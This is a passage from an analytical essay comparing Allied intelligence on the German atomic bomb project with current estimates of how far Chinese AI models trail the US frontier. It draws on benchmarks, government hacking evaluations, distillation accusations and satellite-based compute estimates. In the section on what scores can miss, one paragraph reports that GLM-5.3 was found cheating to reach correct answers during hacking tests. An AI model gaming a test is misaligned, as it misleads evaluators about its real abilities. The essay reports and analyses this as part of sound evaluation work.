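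CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and found a smaller gap. The model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. The two institutes mostly used different hacking tests, so their agreement makes the four-month figure more convincing. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

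### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared these results with those of the leading American models. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. On these figures, K3 was almost level with the American frontier.

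A week later, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. It earns credit for milestones, from crashing the program up to making it run any code the attacker wants, known as arbitrary code execution.

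| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model achieved code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested, but it was well behind the leading models. It never reached the most serious stage of an attack, while they reached it about half the time.

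Converting these results into months is harder. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so by that milestone K3 was only about three months behind. But the strongest American models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. A rival can be close behind in whether its models can do a task at all, yet far behind in how reliably they do it. The joint assessment gives no figure in months, though commentators have credited it with finding that K3 was six months behind. Its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability also rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model before releasing the parameters limited what the institutes could run.

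The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are separate filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. This made the comparison of ability fair, but an ordinary customer could not have repeated the test. A Chinese laboratory that ran ExploitBench on the public American models would presumably run into the filters and underestimate the models' ability. American and British evaluators can therefore measure the ability of Chinese models more accurately than Chinese evaluators can measure that of American ones.

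### Tests since August

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made the Chinese position in hacking look stronger. On 17 September CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Five months is also the time between two models that can both build such exploits, which is not quite the same as the time between two models with equal scores.

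Epoch AI has measured the gap in scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch had reported this result by 23 October, in Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch and AISI used different tests on different models, so comparing this result with AISI's four to seven months from July can't show that the gap was growing again.

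Some of the tests have meanwhile become too easy for American models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two new OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Moonshot had compared with K3 in July, never solved it. Reaching step 17 of The Last Ones is therefore a weaker measure of K3's distance from the frontier in December than it was in the summer.

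### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from two or three months to nine. In a July 2026 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire said China was staying six to eight months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, calculated the 6% gap reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was down to 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

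| Source | What it compares | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average; 4 at least, 14 at most |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Tests in several fields | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
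| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | China and the United States, July 2026 | An analyst's judgement | 6 to 8 months |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of performance | About 3% |
| China Daily | The same | Judgement of Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University | 2 to 3 months |
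| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

The percentages conflict with the other figures less than they seem to. Edwards and Emberson's gap of eight points is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, but the same gap converts to four or seven months. Percentages also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97% and GPT-5.5 at 100% on one set of school mathematics problems, but at 44% and 78% on a software test called PortBench. When both models score close to 100%, the percentage gap must be small, however much they differ on harder work. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which China Daily also cites, put the American lead at 2.7% in March and said that the gap had "effectively closed". Two months later, CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind.

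The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. A gap in months grows every day until the follower releases something better, then drops. This is one reason the gap Epoch measures has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. An evaluator who tests a Chinese model and counts back from its release date measures the gap near its smallest. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure also followed a release, that of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September.

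Some sources also compare different groups of models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Chinese companies keep some models closed, so the gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. All these figures leave out internal models, because outsiders cannot test them.

Ahmed's figure of nine months is a warning about where Chinese models may end up, while the other figures describe where they were. McGuire argues for tighter controls on exports to China, and Zhang leads a Chinese research institute, so each has some reason to favour the number he gives. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its article also quotes Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses, including difficult reasoning and using software tools.

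The best evidence comes from the government institutes and Epoch, which chose their own tests and had no model to sell. They mostly put the Chinese and open-weight models of 2026 four to eight months behind the leading models. Bush's estimate that Germany might be six months or a year ahead implied a gap of similar size, but he had no German product to test, and the United States was actually ahead.

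### What the scores can miss

A low score may mean only that the evaluator did not get the best out of a model. Getting the best out of a model, which evaluators call elicitation, involves the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and how long it may work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had written for it. The same model scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a change more than a third as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and K3. AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models in its July study and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

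A model can also look better than it is if benchmark tasks and solutions on the internet end up in its training data. It may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. The remedy is to keep some tasks private. CAISI's scores on two software tests show why this is worthwhile. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real problems from well-known public software projects. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether models can rewrite a program in another programming language.

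| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Leaked tasks could explain the difference, but so could a developer's focus on the kind of work that famous benchmarks test. PortBench may also be harder. Opus 4.8 dropped too, by 26 points, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a developer trained on the answers. It is safer to conclude that the public test no longer separates these models very well. A rival who relied on it would think the Chinese models were much closer than they are on unfamiliar work.

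Models can also cheat during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing so when it tested the model's hacking skills. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers would have mistaken the cheating for ability. The risk is greater with agents, which work through many steps with real software and so have more chances to come across an answer instead of working it out.

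AISI warns that its July results concern only hacking and do not carry over to other abilities. Even as a test of hacking, The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route through the network. A more serious limitation for judging a race is that these evaluations do not measure how much a model speeds up its own developer's research. Two companies could have equal scores today while one was improving much faster.

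Scores also don't show the effort behind a model. Prices give some indication of what it costs to run. AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a customer could make 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If the cheaper model is good enough for a task, its low price is an achievement that a gap measured in months leaves out. Low prices also help to explain why V4.1 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. But a company may sell below cost to win customers, and the price of using a model is a poor guide to the cost of developing it.

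### Distillation

A released model shows what its developer can now offer, but not how much of that ability the developer created. Some of it may come from distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. This can involve sending a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models.

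McGuire says that all three leading American laboratories and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. In the most specific accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, using American chips it was not supposed to have. The accusers are Moonshot's competitors and a government that wants to restrict China's AI industry, so their claims need to be judged on the evidence.

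Part of the evidence comes from K3 itself. When users ask what it is, it often answers that it is Claude, and its style resembles Fable's. The name is fairly weak evidence that K3's developer questioned Claude, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote, and a model trained on enough of that text could also give the wrong name. The resemblance to Fable is somewhat better evidence, because Fable was new and less of its writing was in circulation. Logs showing who sent the questions would be much stronger evidence than either, but they are held by the companies that run the models.

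The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results are also evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a company that distilled Claude would collect plenty of answers about programming and general knowledge but few about exploits. Its model would do well on general benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put little work into hacking, or if exploits are harder to learn than most benchmark tasks. Other Chinese models do not show this pattern. GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall, and GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by September. Z.ai either developed this ability without answers from American models or found a way to get them.

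Learning from Claude through distillation would not make K3 any less able to break into a weakly defended network, so defenders can still use AISI's figures to estimate how long they have to prepare. But distillation does matter for judging what Moonshot could do alone. If Moonshot depends on the answers of American models, its release gap partly measures how quickly it can copy them. It would have trouble getting ahead this way, and it might slow down if the American companies stopped releasing better models or found a way to block its access. An American company that sped up because K3 was close behind would be reacting partly to its own earlier work.

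It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the ability comes from distillation. McGuire says that distillation can replace only part of the training process, and that a company must still do the rest with its own computing power. A better test would be to see how the models progress when their developers have fewer answers to copy. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons why Chinese models may fall further behind. If they do, that will suggest that the copying mattered, but Ahmed also lists export controls, and it would be unclear which of the two had widened the gap.

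## Materials, power and computing sites

Outsiders can also judge a rival's effort by looking for the resources a large project needs. A government can silence its physicists more easily than it can hide a power station. Isotope plants need electricity, reactors need uranium and cooling, and AI developers need very large numbers of chips.

### The search for German plants

In 1942 Vannevar Bush tried to find German bomb plants through their demand for electricity and cooling water. The idea was sound, since Oak Ridge later used nearly 1% of American electricity. Germany generated roughly a quarter as much electricity as the United States, so a plant of the same size would have taken around 4% of its supply. Producing plutonium took less electricity but far more water. The three reactors at Hanford together produced 750 megawatts of heat, and nearly all of it went into the Columbia River.

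The search found nothing useful. Bush had no access to German electricity accounts, and he could not have identified a bomb plant from heavy demand anyway, because synthetic fuel works, aluminium smelters and chemical factories also used a great deal of power and water. Nobody could say what else to look for, since the Americans had not yet built such a plant. Houghton describes the scientists' own intelligence work in this period as ineffective and notes that no existing agency could do the job. In the summer of 1943 the government therefore put Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, in charge of all atomic intelligence.

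Bush's failure to find a plant was very weak evidence that Germany had none, because his search would probably have missed one.

### Heavy water and uranium ore

The Allies learned more by following materials. The heavy water came from a hydroelectric and fertiliser works at Vemork in southern Norway, then the world's only large source. French agents had removed its entire stock in March 1940, a few weeks before the German invasion. Germany then ordered the works to raise production towards 1.5 tonnes a year, and Norwegians who knew the plant passed its output figures to London.

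These figures set a limit on what Germany could do. The German physicists thought a reactor would need about five tonnes of heavy water, more than three years' output even at the higher rate. And one reactor was a long way from a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in 1944, ran at 0.3 megawatts. At three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, the 6.3 kilograms for a bomb would have taken

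6,300 ÷ (0.75 × 0.3) = 28,000 days,

or 77 years. Engineers could build a much more powerful reactor, but it would have needed a large cooling system, which Allied intelligence might have found.

The Allies did not rely on this calculation. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the heavy-water cells at Vemork in February 1943, American bombers hit the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water. This made sense, because Germany might have had a second source, and the raids were a small effort compared with the possible danger. But the Allies could not have learned from the loss of Vemork whether Germany was also separating isotopes or building a graphite reactor, neither of which needs heavy water.

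Uranium was harder to interpret. When Germany overran Belgium in 1940, it captured more than a thousand tonnes of uranium ore and compounds belonging to Union Minière, the company that mined the rich deposits in the Belgian Congo. It also controlled the old mines at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia. Allied aircraft photographed these mines repeatedly, and analysts estimated how much was being dug out from the growth of the waste heaps between flights. They saw nothing unusual, but this was only mildly reassuring because the Belgian stock was already large enough for several reactors. In April 1945 an Anglo-American team found about 1,100 tonnes of this stock at Stassfurt in central Germany. Most of the ore had never gone into a reactor or a separation plant, which would have been excellent evidence of low German effort if the Allies had known it two years earlier.

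Even when the Allies knew that Germany had taken a material, they could be wrong about why. In 1944 the Alsos mission discovered that a German company, Auer, had removed large stocks of thorium from France. The investigators were worried because a reactor can turn thorium, a metal, into a nuclear explosive, but Auer planned to use it to make toothpaste to sell after the war.

American intelligence also used materials to decide which countries it could ignore. Houghton recounts that it made no considerable effort to watch Japan, because it believed that Japan lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough qualified physicists, and because it had seen no sign of Japanese interest in a bomb. The Japanese army and navy each supported a small project, but the Americans were right that physical constraints would keep Japan from producing a weapon. The same kind of reasoning failed with the Soviet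 Union, because a shortage of material is good evidence only while the rival cannot find more. Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take as long as twenty years, partly because he thought the country had little good uranium ore, but it found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia.

### Radioactivity in rivers and air

A working reactor, unlike an aluminium smelter, leaves radioactive traces. In September 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, proposed testing German rivers for radioactivity. Hanford would pump river water past its uranium and return it to the river, and a German plant of the same design would contaminate the water downstream.

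The Alsos mission tested Rhine water for radioactivity in the autumn of 1944, when Allied troops reached the lower part of the river. An officer collected water from a bridge at Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and the mission sent it to Washington. Somebody added a bottle of French wine with a joking request to test that too. The laboratory found nothing in the water but reported that the wine was radioactive and asked for more, which the mission had to spend time collecting. Wine naturally contains small amounts of radioactive substances, so an analyst has to know what is normal before calling a reading suspicious.

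The clean water was good evidence that no large reactor of the Hanford type was running on the Rhine or its tributaries. The samples could not rule out a reactor on the Elbe or the Danube, an air-cooled reactor, or an isotope separation plant, which releases no fission products. The Germans were preparing their last reactor experiment that autumn at Haigerloch, on a stream that drains into the Rhine through the Neckar, so the officer at Nijmegen was sampling downstream of the project. The experiment would have been far too small to detect even if it had been running.

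The flights covered more ground. Groves asked the physicist Luis Alvarez for a way to detect a reactor from the air, and Alvarez chose xenon-133, a radioactive gas produced by fission. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it escapes up the chimney when workers dissolve used fuel to extract the plutonium. American bombers flew low over Germany in late 1944 with equipment that collected air and trapped the xenon for testing, and again the result was negative. Half of any xenon-133 decays every 5.2 days. After three weeks only

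(1/2)^(21/5.2) ≈ 6%

is left, so the flights could detect only plants that had released gas recently and upwind. A reactor whose fuel was still sealed inside it would probably have escaped them.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to catch a real plant. If false alarms are rare,

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − chance of catching a real plant).

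Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that Germany had a plutonium plant. If only a third of the plausible sites drained into the Rhine, and the Rhine test would detect nine in ten plants there, it had a 30% chance of detecting a plant. A clean result would then lower the probability of a plant to about 15%. If the flights had a 60% chance of detecting a plant, a clean result from them too would lower it to between 6% and 7%, assuming the two tests' chances of missing a plant were independent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why it was worth having several mediocre tests. By late 1944 the Allies had several such tests, none of which had given a positive result.

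Air sampling later worked very well for detecting bombs that had already exploded. The United States learned of the first Soviet test from fallout that an American weather plane collected over the North Pacific in September 1949.

### How outsiders estimate computing power

Training a frontier AI model releases nothing as distinctive as xenon-133, a radioactive gas produced in nuclear reactors. The data centre gives off heat, but so do data centres used for file storage. Analysts therefore start with the chips and the equipment that keeps them running.

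Estimates of computing power need a common unit because chips differ greatly in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia processor that AI companies bought in huge numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both calculate it by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second, using low-precision 8-bit numbers, by the H100's figure. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to about 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 to about 2.5. Peak speed overstates the performance of some chips, because a processor does no work while it waits for data from its memory or from neighbouring chips.

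Analysts can estimate a company's or a country's total supply of AI chips. For Nvidia's chips, they can divide its published revenue, or its big customers' published spending on equipment, by typical prices. Huawei discloses less, so they have to work from what its suppliers can make. Huawei's main constraint at present is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will still have about eleven times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these ratios put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have eleven times as much in total and would still reach only about 11%.

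This calculation resembles the one for heavy water, and it could prove wrong in the same way as Groves's estimate of Soviet ore. Huawei may find a way to use less memory. Huawei is also only one supplier, so its output is not China's total.

The other approach is to examine one site at a time. Satellite pictures show the buildings and the cooling equipment, which has to match the heat that the chips give off. In the United States, a developer that wants to burn gas on site needs an air-quality permit, which lists the turbines, and electricity companies file plans for new connections. These documents show how much power a developer hopes to have, often well before it installs any chips. In China, outsiders use local government announcements and company publicity. Bush also looked for electricity and cooling, but he had no regular pictures or planning documents.

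### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI uses these methods to compare a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX and is the largest AI data centre in the world.

The campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern zone, one building has three cooling towers and another has no visible cooling. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space and need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense rows of cooling equipment. Counting all the buildings would have given a much higher total.

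They then had to decide which of the four buildings were running. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, gives the evidence for each one. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch found these ghosts over the first building in June 2025. Another building still had a crane over it in March 2026, but by May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third was running by August. For the fourth, a local government announced a completion filing in September, and Epoch allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

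| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power available for computers in four buildings | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Power in use, three buildings | Signs of operation; a reported 76% of rack space occupied | 170 megawatts |
| Chips in use | Huawei's estimated sales, with four months from sale to installation | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B |
| Computing power | Huawei's figures for chip performance | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

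The steps are consistent with one another. The 910C chips alone come to 105,000 × 0.76, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and 170 megawatts across 113,000 chips is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. The estimate is still rough, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, according to the central estimate. The range is about 3% to 12% if the figure for Colossus 2 is right, and allowing for uncertainty in that figure would widen it. Even so, Horinger would have to be several times larger than anyone thinks to come close, and on Epoch's projections it will stay far behind until at least 2028.

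The weakest step is inferring the chips from the power, because no satellite can see inside a server. The same number of Nvidia B200s would be worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents, double the top of the range, though they would probably need more power. Huawei has little reason to fill its flagship site with a competitor's products, but assuming the chips are Huawei's would be much less safe at a site with a different owner. Relying on megawatts alone can also lead to an overestimate. Epoch expects Horinger's next building to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, much less computing power per megawatt than the present buildings provide.

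The 7% is also not a comparison of China with the United States, because Horinger is only one of China's sites. Two others probably match or slightly exceed it. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used only 11% of them by August.

### Computing power out of sight

Some of the most powerful chips that Chinese developers use are not made by Huawei or are not located in China. American rules forbid the sale of Nvidia's best processors to Chinese companies, but smugglers bring some in, and companies can rent time on others in foreign data centres. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that China can use remotely at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about twelve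 times the capacity of Horinger and nearly as much as that of Colossus 2. It is also more than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March, which come to about 690,000. If this estimate is even roughly right, an analyst who studied only sites in China would miss a very large part of the computing power available to Chinese developers.

The best-known case is Moonshot's. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of breaking the export rules as well as distilling Claude. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his statement that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". This is a weaker claim than the one in news headlines, that Moonshot had used the chips for K3. Moonshot could have used the Thai servers for K3, for an earlier model or for experiments, and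 "likely" suggests that the American government was itself inferring the purpose.

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) it had not publicly addressed the accusation by 28 July. Its silence is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent company might want to avoid a public argument with Washington. Moonshot may also have worried about Beijing's reaction, since Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes the purchases as a way around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If so, the Chinese government may have known less than it wanted to about Moonshot's computing power.

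A satellite can photograph a data centre in Thailand, and Epoch could estimate how many chips it holds, but the name of the customer renting the computing power is in the landlord's records. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China is using computing power without requiring providers to identify their customers, though it hopes officials secretly have a better estimate.

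A developer can also spread its work over several sites. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so they work best close together, but fast links and better methods reduce the efficiency lost to distance. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and is supposed to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and the figure comes from the network's promoters, so it is poor evidence that anyone can train a frontier model this way, though it is a good reason not to assume that a developer's largest site limits the size of its largest model.

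Knowing a computing site's size doesn't tell outsiders whether it is training a new model, testing ideas for a later one or answering customers' questions, because the cooling fans run in every case. Horinger probably serves many different users. Unless the two sides agree to inspections, outsiders depend on what developers tell them, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power. A company might hesitate to do this, partly because the information would be more useful to a rival than another satellite picture.

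In November, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Washington and the American laboratories had moved to block smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and distillation at the same time. If they succeed, Chinese developers will have to rely more on Huawei, and outsiders will be able to estimate those developers' computing power more accurately. If they only partly succeed, more of the trade will go through middlemen and the estimates will get worse.

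### From computing power to capability

An exact count of a rival's chips is less informative than equivalent knowledge of a nuclear program was in the 1940s. That knowledge would have been very valuable because physics fixed what a bomb required. However clever the Germans were, they could not have made plutonium for one without thousands of megawatt-days of fission. The computation needed for a given AI ability is not fixed, because a better training method produces the same ability with fewer operations, and an analyst cannot see the method in photographs.

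Anthropic provided good evidence of this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier, that many used far fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. Kaplan attributes recent gains in ability more to better methods than to bigger training runs. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their strictest rules, so regulators had made the same assumption as the analysts.

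One of those analysts, Vladimir Nesov, revised his figures the next day. In the comments under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he explained that he had estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from the cost of running them. This required assumptions about the models' size, how heavily the chips were used and the numerical precision of their calculations. He now thinks the training took the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, not 50,000. He also points out that Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, and guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations. The disclosure is therefore compatible with a very large run for Anthropic's strongest models.

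Horinger makes it clear how much this matters. Epoch puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the speed, and chips in a big training run might achieve 30% of their peak. A run of 10^26 operations would then take

10^26 ÷ (0.8 × 10^20 × 0.3) ≈ 4.2 million seconds,

or 48 days. A run the size of Nesov's guess for Fable 5 would take less than five months. This assumes that Huawei's chips work reliably together in such numbers and that nobody else is using them, so the real times would be longer. But a site with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 could plausibly carry out the final training of a frontier model, if its owner knew the methods.

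The first building at Horinger, with 19,000 H100-equivalents and 42 megawatts, could do the smaller run by itself in about seven months. Many ordinary data centres use that much power. A secret AI project would therefore be much harder for an outsider to find than Oak Ridge, and finding nothing would be weaker evidence that no project existed.

Measuring the training more directly would not solve the problem either. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes much of the computing power, and the standard measure of its success is loss, where lower is better. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, so an analyst who ranked the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same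 loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Later training, which loss does not capture, probably made most of the difference.

Computing power still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use it for experiments, for producing training data and for the later stages of training. Most of the runs before the final one fail or produce only a minor finding. Colossus 2 could do about fourteen large runs in the time Horinger needs for one. A developer with that advantage can try more ideas and serve more customers, and should discover better methods sooner. A smaller rival can then catch up with less computing power if it learns those methods from a paper, a former employee or the model's answers. This helps explain how Chinese developers could be only four to eight months behind on most tests when their largest sites are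 so much smaller.

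## Informants, captured records and inspection

Someone present at German leaders' meetings could tell the Allies what had been decided, which photographs and water samples could not show. People provided some of the best evidence about the German project and some of the worst.

### Hearsay among physicists

Physicists who had fled Europe still had friends and former students there, and in 1942 they began passing on news of their German colleagues. On 1 June, Leo Szilard wrote to Arthur Compton, who then led the American bomb research, that the Germans might already have achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Houghton, the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer had told one of his sons, who told a Dr Marshall, a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, and Marshall told Szilard.

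The story was false, since no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction. Heisenberg and Döpel were getting encouraging results in Leipzig at about that time, and somebody along the way may have turned "more neutrons than before" into "a chain reaction", but that is only a guess. The story changed hands four times before it reached Compton. If each person had an 80% chance of passing it on accurately, the chance that it arrived intact was

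0.8^4 ≈ 41%,

and even an intact story would only have been as good as Dessauer's own information. Compton nevertheless agreed with Szilard that the government had to find out more. Three weeks later he warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they could be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due.

Hearsay was more useful for simple facts, such as a place and a date, which are easier to pass on accurately than a claim about neutrons. That autumn the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf learned that Heisenberg was going to lecture in Zurich. The news had passed from two visitors to a physicist in Zurich, and then to a colleague at Princeton, who relayed it. Bethe and Weisskopf first thought of sending someone to talk to Heisenberg, but any question about a bomb would have revealed that the Allies were interested in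 one. They proposed kidnapping him instead, with Weisskopf making the trip. The military turned them down, and Weisskopf later called the idea harebrained.

The British had started to follow German physicists much earlier. In 1940 their scientists listed the people a German bomb project would need, then searched the course lists of German universities to see who was still teaching. In *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, an interview excerpt from the American Institute of Physics, Peierls recalls advising intelligence officers to find out where such people were. Robert Oppenheimer gave Major Furman a similar watch list in 1943. In a letter that September, he argued that Germany could hardly run an effective programme without these specialists, so it was worth knowing where they were and what they were doing.

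Tracking physicists' whereabouts was a good method, because a bomb project would probably have gathered the best ones in one place or at least taken them away from their students. Major Horace Calvert, an officer in London, eventually found recent addresses for most of the people he was looking for. But an address didn't show what a physicist was working on. In Rome in June 1944, the American agent Moe Berg saw a letter in which Heisenberg mentioned that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" of southern Germany. Heisenberg might have moved there to build a bomb or to escape air raids.

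First-hand witnesses could also mislead. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. The conversation had left Bohr with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Heisenberg later gave a very different account, claiming that German physicists had been in a position to steer their government away from a bomb. If Bohr told Furman of his impression, as Houghton assumes, it was alarming evidence from an eminent and honest man. But it was more than two years old, and the German army had since given up the project.

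### What London knew

According to Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian science editor in Berlin who spied for Britain, learned in June 1942 that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. He learned this when he joined a group of physicists at a Berlin restaurant, just after some of them had met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and senior officers. He flew to Oslo and told the Norwegian underground, which passed his reports to London. He also reported that the German scientists thought the British and Americans could not build a bomb either.

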